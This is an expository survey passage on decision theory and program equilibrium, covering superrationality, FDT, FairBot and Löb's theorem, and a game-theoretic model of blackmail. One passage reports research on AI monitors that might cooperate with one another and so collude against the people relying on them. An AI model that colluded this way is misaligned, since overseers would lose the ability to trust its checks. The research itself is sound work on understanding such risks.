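The advice to defect against rocks has an exception. Suppose one opponent in ten is a rock that cooperates, and the other nine cooperate only with players who would cooperate both with them and with a rock. An agent who would cooperate with both kinds of opponent gets 3 every time. If she would defect against rocks, she gets 5 from a rock and 1 from everyone else, an average of 1.4. FDT recommends cooperating with the rock here, because the other players' moves depend on how she would treat it. With these payoffs, this holds as long as rocks make up less than half of her opponents.

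### Superrationality

The idea that similar reasoners should cooperate is older than timeless decision theory. Hofstadter (1985) argues in *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his *Scientific American* columns, that if reasoning alone determines what to do in a symmetric game, it leads everyone to the same choice. Two schoolchildren in different states who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39, although neither influences the other. Ideal reasoners in a single Prisoner's Dilemma will likewise all cooperate or all defect. Each prefers everyone cooperating to everyone defecting, so each cooperates.

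Hofstadter calls such reasoners superrational. They must be rational, rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. He also considers whether they might do better by choosing at random. If two players each cooperate with probability r, each has an expected payoff of 1 + 3r − r². This rises from 1 to 3 as r goes from 0 to 1, so both do best by cooperating with certainty.

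In 1983 he tested the idea on twenty friends. Each received a letter asking for a single move, C (cooperate) or D (defect), to be played against each of the other nineteen. For each pairing, the magazine would pay a player $5, $3, $1 or $0, depending on the two moves. The friends were told not to consult anyone and to telephone their answers the same day. If all twenty cooperated, each would get $57, and if all defected, each would get $19. A lone defector would get $95, and the others $54 each.

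Fourteen friends defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several defectors gave the dominance argument. Robert Axelrod, whose research had shown how well cooperative strategies do in the repeated game, saw no reason to cooperate in a game played only once. The philosopher Daniel Dennett cooperated because he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it. Another friend did not want a magazine to name him as a defector, and a third tossed a coin. No cooperator gives the superrational argument in the replies that Hofstadter quotes.

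Scott Buresh came closest to treating himself as typical. He noticed that he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, guessed that about a third of the others would cooperate, and defected. Hofstadter thought he should also have asked what would follow if everyone reasoned as he did. But Buresh's forecast was nearly right, and if he had cooperated while the others' moves stayed the same, he would have got $18 instead of $43. His friends were similar enough to him that he could predict their choices, but that does not mean their choices depended on his conclusion.

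We can use the formula with c and d to estimate how much dependence he would have needed. Suppose some of the other nineteen players will reach whatever conclusion he does, and the rest choose independently of him. If the rest all defect, he does better by cooperating only if at least seven players will match his choice. If the rest all cooperate, he needs at least ten. The friends' answers show that intelligence and identical instructions are not enough to make people choose alike. They don't show what the friends ought to have done, and twenty friends of one man are a small and unusual sample.

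Similarity can also make cooperation harder. Hofstadter's friend, the mathematician Bob Wolf, imagined twenty people, each alone with a button. Anyone who pushes it gets $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining looks like the obvious choice, and it is the better one as long as each of the others independently has less than about an 11 per cent chance of pushing. But someone who feels a slight doubt may infer that the others feel it too. That gives her reason to doubt more, and she must then assume that their doubt has grown as well. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt", and it is worse among people who expect each other to think alike.

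### Binmore's objection

The economist Ken Binmore objects that the twin argument wrongly limits the possible outcomes to the diagonal of the payoff table, where both players make the same move. Two rational players may well end up on the diagonal, but we can conclude that only after working out which move is rational. A player who is still deciding can choose either move, whatever the other does. On this view, comparing only (3, 3) with (1, 1) ignores the outcomes that make defecting attractive.

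Soares and Fallenstein reply that two identical deterministic agents always make the same move, so neither can defect while the other cooperates. This follows from how the players are described, not from an assumption about what rational people do. The reply therefore works for exact copies, though Binmore could say that two players who can reach only two of the four outcomes are not playing a Prisoner's Dilemma. It does not help Hofstadter, whose friends could and did make different moves.

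When the match is imperfect, all four outcomes can occur, and the case for cooperating depends on how likely each one is. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn represented this with the concept of a dependency equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, the players' moves may be correlated, and each player's move is the best one given what it indicates about the others, whereas a Nash equilibrium holds the others' moves fixed. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) extends the concept to games in which players are unsure about each other. Mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma can be a dependency equilibrium. Mutual defection can be one too, if each player believes that the other would defect whatever she did. A player can use the concept to identify which beliefs would support cooperation, but not to decide whether to hold them.

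### A simulated population

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, tested whether agents who reason this way do well among agents who don't. In the simulation, 10,000 agents met in random pairs and played one-shot Prisoner's Dilemmas. Each agent received 7 for mutual cooperation and 4 for mutual defection, while a lone defector received 10 and a lone cooperator 1. A third of the agents always defected, as followers of causal decision theory (CDT) would, a third always cooperated, and a third followed FDT.

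Before choosing, each agent received a signal of the other's type that was correct 90 per cent of the time. Topper assumed that two FDT agents who received the same signal would always make the same move. The FDT agents therefore calculated that they should cooperate with anyone who appeared to follow FDT and defect against everyone else, including apparent unconditional cooperators. In the first generation, an FDT agent's expected score was 6.8 points per game, compared with 6.1 for a defector and 3.1 for a cooperator.

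Each generation consisted of 100 rounds. Topper then copied 1 per cent of the agents, with high scorers more likely to be chosen, removed 1 per cent, with low scorers more likely to be chosen, and changed 0.1 per cent to a random type. FDT agents came to dominate the population. They also came to dominate in six runs with random payoffs and in a run where defectors began with a majority of about nine to one. Without random changes of type, the defectors kept that majority. When the signal was correct 60 per cent of the time or less, the FDT agents always defected and did no better than the defectors. They began to win when it was correct about 65 per cent of the time.

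The result depends heavily on how the agents recognise each other. The signal reflects an agent's true type, so nobody can imitate a follower of FDT. Suppose a mimic gave off the FDT signal as reliably as FDT agents do but always defected. In a population of FDT agents, it would average 9.4 points per game, while the FDT agents would average 6.7 with each other. Mimics would therefore spread until they were common enough for the FDT agents to stop cooperating.

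The simulation also doesn't test FDT's reasoning against that of evidential decision theory (EDT), which Topper left out and which could recommend the same moves here. A program with no decision theory, built to cooperate with its own type and defect against others, would do just as well. The simulation supports the narrower claim that agents can benefit from cooperating with their own kind even if they recognise each other imperfectly. Topper also acknowledges that the model is odd in one respect, since an agent who receives a wrong signal still defects even when every agent follows FDT and knows that the others do.

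### Whether two systems compute the same function

Topper decided which agents in the simulation shared a decision function. In other cases, agents share one only if some fact makes it so. MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is no fact of the matter about whether a physical process carries out a particular algorithm.

MacAskill imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one does not. If the sign means the same in both countries, the foreign calculator works out the answer and then flips its sign, so the two run different algorithms. If the sign means "positive" in the foreign country, they run the same algorithm and differ only in notation. The physical facts about the machines are the same in both cases. MacAskill concludes that whether the algorithms match depends on how people interpret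 the displays, and he thinks a theory of rational choice should not rest on that.

A defender of FDT can answer that the two machines need not run the same algorithm. Someone who learns what the ordinary calculator shows can work out what the foreign one shows, whatever the minus sign means. Likewise, if an opponent always does the opposite of what an agent does, his move depends on her computation as much as a twin's would, and she can take this into account without deciding whether they "really" share a function.

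This answer handles the calculators, but it makes the theory rely on a general notion of dependence instead of sameness. FDT still needs a way to tell when one process depends on the result of a computation elsewhere and when the two merely tend to agree, because that distinction separates Newcomb's predictor from the smoking lesion.

MacAskill raises two further objections. He argues that FDT does not recommend taking one box in most versions of Newcomb's problem, although the theory's supporters regard that choice as one of its main attractions. For instance, a predictor might forecast people's choices from where they grew up, without modelling their reasoning. The forecast would then be evidence about an agent's choice without depending on her computation, and FDT would recommend taking both boxes. His second objection is that FDT's recommendation can depend on arbitrarily small changes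 in the world. If a predictor's method changed gradually from a crude statistical rule into a model of the agent, the recommendation would switch at some point from taking both boxes to taking one.

The second of these objections is weaker if dependence comes in degrees. The values of cooperating and defecting change smoothly as c and d change, and a switch where those values are equal is unremarkable because every theory that compares expected values has such points. But a follower of FDT can give this answer only if she can measure the degree of dependence, and Topper considers the lack of a method for finding such connections the theory's biggest open problem.

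### Supposing that a function gives a different output

Even an agent who knew exactly which systems shared her function would have to ask what would happen if the function gave an output it doesn't give. In standard logic, every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion). If the function outputs "defect", then it follows logically that she gets a million dollars if it outputs "cooperate", and also that she gets nothing if it outputs "cooperate".

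People nevertheless seem to reason sensibly about some impossible suppositions, which philosophers call counterpossibles. Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* gives the example of internet security, much of which relies on certain mathematical problems having no quick solution. Someone can describe what would go wrong if these problems had a quick solution, and the description would still make sense after a proof that they have none. The paper tries two ways of making counterpossibles precise for updateless decision theory, Dai's close relative of FDT.

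The graph-based attempt works like the formula for FDT, except that the agent sets the node for her algorithm to each available policy instead of each act. The graph is hard to draw because a detailed description of the world lists particles, not algorithms. It is unclear how the agent would recognise her algorithm in an opponent if the opponent's programmer had written it in another language or disguised it.

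Even a search that found every copy of the agent's algorithm would miss some opponents whose choices depend on hers. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent who does what the agent does 80 per cent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The right graph would make his move depend on her algorithm and on a source of chance. With their payoffs, she would then cooperate, because she would expect 1.6 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting. But his program is not a copy of hers, so the search would miss it. An opponent who relies on a rough model of her is even harder to represent, because no rule specifies how much a change in her algorithm should change his. The graph-based method therefore has to be given p, or c and d.

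The proof-based attempt treats the whole situation as one computation instead of a graph. This computation contains the agent's algorithm and produces her payoff. The procedure lists the possible payoffs from best to worst. For each payoff in turn, it goes through the available acts and looks for a proof that if the algorithm outputs that act, the agent receives that payoff. The proofs are in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers. The procedure picks the first act for which it finds a proof.

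Soares and Fallenstein apply this procedure to identical players with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The procedure finds no proof that either act yields 3, because the players always make the same move. It then finds a proof that cooperating yields 2, so it cooperates. It needs no separate input identifying the other player as a copy, because the proof covers that.

The procedure defines the best choice but is not a usable program, because no computer can always determine whether a proof exists. It also works only when the axioms can prove exactly what an act leads to. This excludes games that involve chance, such as the one against the opponent who matches 80 per cent of the time.

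A deeper problem is that the principle of explosion can make the procedure identify the wrong act as best. Suppose a program always outputs Low, where High yields 3, Medium yields 2 and Low yields 1. The procedure may select Medium as the program's best act. The axioms prove that the program never outputs Medium, so they also prove that if it does, the payoff is 3. If the procedure considers Medium before High, it finds this vacuous proof first and stops.

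Tsvi Benson-Tilsen showed in 2014 that the trouble does not arise when the procedure is choosing for itself. Suppose the axioms proved that it would not choose some act. They would then also prove that this act led to the best payoff, and the procedure would choose it, contradicting the first proof, unless it had already found another act that led to the best payoff. So if the axioms are consistent, the procedure gets the best payoff that they can prove is attainable. Soares and Fallenstein still find its mistakes about other programs troubling and doubt that logical implication is the right way to understand what would happen if an agent chose differently.

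In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz (2018), a philosopher who refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal, criticises FDT's verdicts on cases in which the agent can see what the predictor has done. One is Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In the version Topper uses, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the second box if and only if he expects the agent to take only that box on seeing both full. An agent who sees both boxes full is certain to get $1,000 more by taking both. Schwarz holds that this is the rational choice, even though most people who would choose this way never see a full second box. FDT recommends leaving the $1,000, which requires the agent to suppose that if she took both boxes, the million in front of her would probably not be there.

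Topper concedes that such suppositions may not make literal sense, and prefers to judge them by the results agents get from using them. He adds that followers of CDT also suppose things that could not happen. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects FDT only because its suppositions are strange, but it does not answer Schwarz, who grants that people who take one box end up richer but denies that this makes their choice rational.

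No one has yet supplied the missing theory of counterpossibles. Levinstein and Soares acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*Journal of Philosophy*, 2020) that they lack a full account. Alexander Kocurek has since argued that the problem arises only under a fairly strong assumption, which rarely holds for human agents but may hold for artificial ones. One reason to expect this difference is that a person does not know exactly which function her reasoning computes, so she can suppose that it outputs "cooperate" without contradicting anything she knows. For a program that can read its own code, the same supposition may contradict what it knows. But if the program can also read its opponent's code, it can try to prove what the opponent will do instead of estimating how alike they are.

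## Cooperation between programs that read each other's code

Two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma even if they are not copies of each other. In this version of the game, each player submits a program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code and outputs a move, and the players get the payoffs for those moves. The rules also need to cover programs that run forever, for example by counting a failure to halt as Defect.

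Choosing a program is a move in a larger game, which ordinary game theory can analyse. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if neither player could do better by changing only their own program. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term in 2004. Two programs that always defect are a program equilibrium of the Prisoner's Dilemma, because a player can get at most 1 against a program that always defects. Other program equilibria lead to mutual cooperation.

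### Recognising a copy

The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, credits the idea to R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988, with later versions by Ariel Rubinstein and Tennenholtz. Later writers call the program CliqueBot. It can produce its own text for the comparison without outside help, because programmers know how to write programs that reproduce their own text.

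If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one of them switches to any other program, the remaining CliqueBot defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. The pair is also an equilibrium in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma, since a player who switched to a program that pressed Nuke would get −100.

This argument avoids Binmore's objection that the twin argument wrongly ignores outcomes in which the players move differently, because each player considers every program she could submit and finds that none gets 5 from a CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues note that Binmore himself discussed players who exchange their codes before a game, although he regarded cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma as irrational.

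The equilibrium is fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that a player can break it by adding a comment to her code. Computers ignore comments, so the program would behave as before, but its text would no longer match and both programs would defect. The same happens if the players write CliqueBot in different programming languages. A player could give her program a list of other texts to accept, but she would have to work out in advance which programs to include.

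### Running the other program

A program could instead run its opponent's program, with its own code as the input, and copy the resulting move. It will then cooperate with a program that always cooperates and defect against one that always defects. But when two such programs meet, the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on, so neither ever produces a move.

Oesterheld repaired this in 2019 with a program called the ε-grounded FairBot, where ε (epsilon) stands for a small probability. *Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) describes the program as cooperating outright 1 per cent of the time and otherwise running its opponent and copying its move. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends as soon as one program cooperates outright, which takes 99 simulations on average. Each earlier program in the chain then copies the cooperation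 of the program it simulated, back to the start. Both programs therefore always cooperate, and the probability that they never finish is zero.

Because of this repair, the grounded FairBot cooperates 1 per cent of the time against a program that always defects, so its owner gets 0.99 on average instead of 1. The probability of cooperating outright, ε, must also be low enough that the other player cannot exploit it. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, two grounded FairBots are an equilibrium if ε is at most one third. Above that, a player would gain by submitting a program that defects some of the time. Oesterheld gives a lone defector 4 instead of 5, which raises the limit to two thirds.

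Simulation becomes harder with more players. In a three-player game, a program that runs both of its opponents 99 per cent of the time starts 1.98 simulations on average, and each of those starts another 1.98, so the process may never end. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to set the number of layers of simulation and passes a shortened sequence to the programs it runs, so each layer has fewer layers below it.

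### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot, the main program that Barasz and colleagues study, uses proof instead of simulation. It cooperates if it can prove from the axioms of Peano arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. These axioms can be used to reason about programs because the texts of programs and proofs can be encoded as numbers.

If PA proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Its move against another FairBot is harder to work out. Each will cooperate if it can prove that the other will, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look consistent. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists a version of this question, and none gave a correct answer with a valid argument. Most expected the programs to wait for each other until both gave up and defected.

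In fact they cooperate, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Let □P be the sentence "there is a proof of P in PA". This is a sentence about numbers, so PA can be used to reason about it. Let PA ⊢ P mean that PA does prove P. Löb's theorem is then:

If PA ⊢ (□P → P), then PA ⊢ P.

In words, if PA proves "if P is provable in PA, then P is true", then PA proves P. Suppose P is the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture about prime numbers. Anyone who trusts PA will believe that if PA proves the hypothesis, then the hypothesis is true. But PA can prove this claim only if it can prove the hypothesis itself.

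The proof of the theorem uses a sentence S that refers to itself. Logicians have a standard way to construct S so that PA proves it equivalent to □S → P, or "if this sentence is provable, then P".

Suppose S is provable. Then □S → P is provable too, because it is equivalent to S. □S is also provable, since PA can check a proof of S. Together these give a proof of P. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, so PA ⊢ (□S → □P). The theorem assumes that PA ⊢ (□P → P), and combining the two gives PA ⊢ (□S → P). This is equivalent to S, so PA proves S. It therefore proves □S as well, and P follows.

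The theorem applies to two FairBots even if their source code differs. Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and let B be "the second FairBot cooperates with the first". The symbol ∧ means "and".

1. PA ⊢ (□A → B) ∧ (□B → A). This follows from the two programs' code, since each cooperates if there is a proof that the other does.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B). By line 1, if A and B are both provable, both programs cooperate.
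3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). Anyone who can prove two statements together can prove each separately.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B). This combines lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B. This is Löb's theorem, with A ∧ B in place of P.

A proof therefore exists that both programs cooperate. Each program finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates itself. Neither has to cooperate first and trust the other to follow. Barasz and colleagues credit the result to Vladimir Slepnev.

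Two FairBots are also a program equilibrium. If a player switches to another program that provably cooperates with FairBot, FairBot cooperates and she gets 3. Otherwise FairBot defects and she gets at most 1. Unlike CliqueBot, FairBot cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some versions that look for proofs from different axioms.

The programs cooperate because they search for a proof that their opponent will cooperate. CupodBot, the opposite of FairBot, defects if it can prove that its opponent will defect and otherwise cooperates. The same argument, with the two moves exchanged, shows that two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous than FairBot because it cooperates by default.

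Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, solved the open problem of what happens when FairBot meets CupodBot and both have the same limit on proof length. Swapping the words "cooperate" and "defect" throughout either program's code turns it into the other program. The paper's proof system treats the two words alike, so swapping them in both programs also swaps the moves the programs make. If both cooperated, the swap would make both defect. But the same two programs are still playing each other after the swap, so they cannot go from both cooperating to both defecting. Both defecting is impossible for the same reason, so exactly one of them cooperates. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so the one that cooperates must be CupodBot. FairBot's owner therefore gets 5 and CupodBot's owner gets 0.

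### Exploiting a program that always cooperates

CooperateBot cooperates with everyone, like the rock with "cooperate" painted on it. FairBot can easily prove that CooperateBot will cooperate, so it cooperates too. FairBot's owner gets 3, but would have got 5 if FairBot had defected.

Barasz and colleagues regard FairBot's behaviour here as a fault and give a joking example. Someone with a cold is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it might start an outbreak, but this is very unlikely. With suitable payoffs, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that always cooperates. Cooperating in return would mean going out and infecting her friends, which no one would think she should do.

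Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it, and PrudentBot's owner gets 5.

PrudentBot needs a stronger set of axioms for the second test. To prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot, PrudentBot has to prove that FairBot will find no proof that DefectBot cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, including that DefectBot cooperates, and FairBot would then cooperate with DefectBot. Kurt Gödel proved that PA cannot prove its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. PrudentBot therefore carries out the second test in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. FairBot passes this test, and so does PrudentBot itself, because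 it too defects against DefectBot. Only the first test remains, and the argument from Löb's theorem applies to it as before.

These are the payoffs for each pairing, with the row program's owner first:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | (3, 3) | (0, 5) | (3, 3) | (0, 5) |
| **DefectBot** | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 1) |
| **FairBot** | (3, 3) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |
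| **PrudentBot** | (5, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 3) | (3, 3) |

PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot against all four programs, but only because it considers how its opponent treats a third program. Consider a program that looks only at what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour towards itself. If this program provably cooperates with FairBot, then FairBot provably cooperates with it, just as CooperateBot does. The program therefore cannot tell FairBot from CooperateBot, so it cooperates with both.

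No program, including PrudentBot, is the best against every opponent. For any program X, someone could write a program that cooperates with everything except X. Another program might cooperate only with programs that provably cooperate with CooperateBot, and FairBot would get 3 against it while PrudentBot would get only 1. This resembles the earlier case in which it is worth cooperating with rocks because other players care how one treats the rocks. Barasz and colleagues think that programs with such arbitrary rules are unlikely to arise naturally, but they found no precise way to exclude these opponents when defining a best program.

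### Limited computation

FairBot as described so far would never finish running if the proof it is looking for did not exist. Critch studied a version that checks only proofs of up to k characters and therefore always finishes. If k is very small, two of these programs defect against each other because no useful proof is short enough. To find out what happens for larger k, Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

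Let p(k) be the sentence "two FairBots with limit k cooperate", and let □ₖ mean "there is a proof of at most k characters". FairBot's code implies that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, and this implication is provable. By Critch's theorem, there is then some k̂ such that p(k) is provable for every k above k̂. This holds because a single general argument covers all these values of k, and applying it to a particular k mainly adds the characters needed to write k down. The number of digits in k grows much more slowly than k, so the proof fits within the limit once k is large enough.

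The result also covers programs that are not FairBots. Any two programs will cooperate if each cooperates whenever it finds a short enough proof that the other will, and if each allows longer proofs for opponents with longer code. Their limits on proof length may differ, as long as both are high enough.

Nobody has calculated how high that is. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists finding an explicit value for k̂ as an open problem and refers to a "repaired" version of the cooperation argument, which suggests that some details of the original needed correcting. The basic result still looks secure. Duclaux and colleagues proved it for one fully specified proof system and checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematics. They reasoned about the programs instead of running them, because searching every proof up to a useful length would take far too long.

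PrudentBot is harder to adapt because it would have to prove that its opponent's search for a proof fails, and that proof may be longer than any the opponent's search covered. Mathematicians do not know whether a proof of about the same length would be enough. PrudentBot could use a higher limit for its second test, but no one knows in general how much higher it needs to be.

### Whether different cooperators work together

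A player who wants to cooperate might submit FairBot while the other submits a program that relies on simulation. Oesterheld asked whether such programs would cooperate with each other, comparing FairBot, PrudentBot, the grounded FairBot and CIMCIC, which Critch, Michael Dennis and Stuart Russell proposed in 2022. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove the statement "if I cooperate, my opponent will cooperate". This is easier to prove than FairBot's condition, that the opponent will cooperate.

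All four cooperate with each other, after a small change to PrudentBot. FairBot's game against the grounded FairBot shows why. If FairBot cooperates, the grounded FairBot always cooperates too, either outright or by copying what it sees. So if there is a proof that the grounded FairBot cooperates, FairBot will find it and cooperate, and the grounded FairBot will then cooperate as well. This meets the condition for Löb's theorem, which implies that such a proof exists. CIMCIC does not need the theorem here, since it can prove directly that the grounded FairBot will match its cooperation.

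The original PrudentBot would defect against the grounded FairBot, which fails the second test because it cooperates with DefectBot 1 per cent of the time. In Oesterheld's version, the second test requires only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with some minimum probability, so the grounded FairBot passes if that minimum is 99 per cent or lower. CliqueBot cooperates with none of the four.

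Any pair of the four programs is an equilibrium. Two players can therefore choose different methods and write their programs separately, and still get the benefits of cooperation. But the four programs had the same purpose, and programs with other aims may not work together as well. FairBot and CupodBot, for example, both respond to proofs about their opponents, but when they play each other, one of them is exploited.

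### When the code is only partly visible

All these results assume that each program reads its opponent's true and complete code. Barasz and colleagues call this assumption artificial and do not claim that intelligent agents in general will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. Duclaux and colleagues studied programs that receive only partial information about each other. They were interested in AI systems that are supposed to check one another's work. If those systems cooperated with each other, they would be colluding against the people who rely on them.

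They proved that partial information about the opponent's program makes no difference if each player can always find another program that makes whatever move she wants but looks the same to her opponent. In that case, the outcomes of program equilibria in which neither player chooses her program at random are exactly the equilibrium outcomes of the original game, so both players defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma. For example, if a player can only test her opponent's program on inputs that he knows, he can submit a program that cooperates on those inputs and defects in the actual game.

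Duclaux and colleagues also ran simulations with eight programs. Each program received probabilities for which of the eight its opponent was, and cooperated if the probability of facing one it would cooperate with reached a set threshold. With a threshold of one half, full cooperation became an equilibrium once information about how the programs behave removed 14 per cent of the uncertainty about the opponent. With a threshold of 80 per cent, the information had to remove 48 per cent. When the programs required certainty, the information had to identify the opponent exactly. These figures apply to eight chosen programs and one set of payoffs, so they are less informative than the general pattern that higher thresholds require more information.

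Even when a large neural network's code is visible, it may be too hard to interpret for anyone to prove much about what the network will do. Cooper and colleagues consider simulation more practical here, because it requires only that a program can run its opponent.

Another approach is to have a language model read the code and estimate what it does. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested language models in games where programs receive each other's source code. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, had a language model read an opponent's program, write a program in response and improve it using its scores. They report success in several coordination games and a simulated food-gathering task. Using language models makes program equilibrium more practical, but this approach lacks FairBot's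 guarantee, because a model that misreads an opponent's code may cooperate with a program that defects.

### Why cooperation does not require functional decision theory

None of these equilibria requires the players to follow functional decision theory (FDT). Conitzer and Oesterheld analyse the game from the viewpoint of the two people who submit the programs, using only ordinary Nash equilibrium. A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) who expects the other player to submit FairBot has a causal reason to submit FairBot herself. Her program is a conditional commitment that the other program can read, so her choice of code causes the other program to cooperate.

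CDT and FDT seem to recommend different moves if the agent is the program itself. Critch imagines two FairBots running on computers in separate rooms that will print their moves at the same moment. By the time one of them has found its proof, nothing it prints can affect the other, so CDT seems to recommend that it print "defect". But a program that would do this is not FairBot, and the other program would have found no proof that it cooperates. FDT gives an agent in this position a reason to cooperate. A program that only carries out its instructions doesn't need a reason, so the mathematical result holds whichever decision theory is correct. Conitzer and Oesterheld point out that the analysis also doesn't settle how an agent should learn such behaviour, or reason its way to it, on its own.

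### Other equilibria

Mutual defection remains an equilibrium however well the programs can read each other, but players won't necessarily end up there. In Duclaux and colleagues' simulations with fully visible code, programs with higher payoffs became more common over time, and every population they tried ended in full cooperation. For two of the pairings, this result assumed an answer to an unsolved question about the length of proofs. Under the opposite assumption, about 96 per cent of the populations reached full cooperation. In some runs only the FairBot with limited proofs survived, but in most it shared the population with CooperateBot and another program that cooperated with both. A population of CooperateBots alone would not have lasted, because defectors could have exploited it.

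Many unequal outcomes are equilibria too. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can give the players any payoffs they could get by choosing their moves independently, possibly at random, as long as each gets at least her minimax payoff. Her minimax payoff is the most she can be sure of getting if everyone else tries to minimize her payoff. In the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, that payoff is 1, because a player can always defect.

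Suppose, for example, that both players submit the same program, which defects unless the other player's program is an exact copy of it. If it is, the program cooperates when run for the first player and tosses a coin between cooperating and defecting when run for the second. The first player gets 1.5 on average and the second gets 4. Neither gains by switching to another program, since that would get her at most 1. Equilibrium therefore does not determine how the players should divide the benefits of cooperation, and Barasz and colleagues list this among their open problems.

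Adding Nuke greatly increases the number of equilibria, because either player can now reduce the other's payoff to −100. Suppose both players submit the same program, which presses Nuke unless the other program is an exact copy of itself. If it is a copy, the program defects when playing for the first player and cooperates when playing for the second, so the first player gets 5 and the second gets 0. In the ordinary game this could not be an equilibrium, because the second player would submit DefectBot and get at least 1. Here any other program would get her −100, so she cannot gain by switching.

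## How blackmail succeeds against an agent that adapts to its opponent

In that equilibrium, both players submit the same lopsided program, and it is unclear why the second player would choose it. *The Blackmail Equation* (Armstrong, 2010) describes how one player could get a lopsided outcome without the other's agreement. Armstrong credits the model to Yudkowsky, who had presented it at a decision theory workshop. In the model, one player chooses a rule for responding to the other, who takes the rule as given and chooses her best response to it.

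### The baron and the countess

A baron and a countess have had an affair, and both would suffer if it became public. The baron can reveal it or stay silent, and the countess can pay him or refuse. These are the payoffs, with the baron's first:

| | Countess pays | Countess does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Baron reveals** | (−90, −110) | (−100, −100) |
| **Baron stays silent** | (10, −10) | (0, 0) |

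If the baron reveals the affair, he and the countess each lose 100, and if she pays him, 10 moves from her to him. If each simply chose an act, there would be no blackmail. The baron is 100 better off staying silent whatever the countess does, and she is 10 better off not paying whatever he does. In the only Nash equilibrium, she doesn't pay, he stays silent, and both get 0. The result is the same if she acts first and he can respond as he likes, because she can foresee that he will stay silent even if she refuses.

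Armstrong therefore has the baron choose a tactic, which fixes how he will respond to each thing the countess might do. He has four:

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she does not pay | Her best reply | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anti-blackmail** | Reveal | Stay silent | Do not pay | (0, 0) |
| **Blabbermouth** | Reveal | Reveal | Do not pay | (−100, −100) |
| **Not-a-word** | Stay silent | Stay silent | Do not pay | (0, 0) |
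| **Blackmail** | Stay silent | Reveal | Pay | (10, −10) |

Only blackmail gives the countess a reason to pay, since she loses 10 by paying and 100 by refusing. Blackmail is also the only tactic that gets the baron more than 0, so he chooses it. With these payoffs she would pay any sum below 100, so the baron could demand far more than 10.

Because the countess pays, the baron never has to reveal the affair. Armstrong points out that the baron could equally well threaten to burn down his own palace and sell his children into slavery. He loses nothing by making a threat, however much carrying it out would hurt him, as long as he can commit himself to it and she gives in.

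The countess may pay even if she isn't certain he will carry out his threat. Suppose she thinks he will reveal the affair with probability p if she refuses and r if she pays. Refusing is worth −100p to her and paying is worth −10 − 100r, so she pays if p exceeds r by more than 0.1. A blackmailer who would probably talk anyway gives her little reason to pay, even if she is sure he would carry out his threat.

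### Superior epistemic vantage

For the blackmail to work, the baron has to act after the countess, so that he can respond to what she does and she cannot respond to what he does. He also has to be able to commit himself to a tactic beforehand, and she has to believe that he has done so. Armstrong restates these conditions for two agents who follow explicit decision procedures:

- Both are rational, and each has the other's source code.
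- The countess chooses between two acts, while the baron chooses among tactics that depend on her act.
- The countess treats the baron's tactic as a fixed fact that she cannot influence.
- The baron's model of her includes the fact that she treats it this way.

Yudkowsky calls the baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage".

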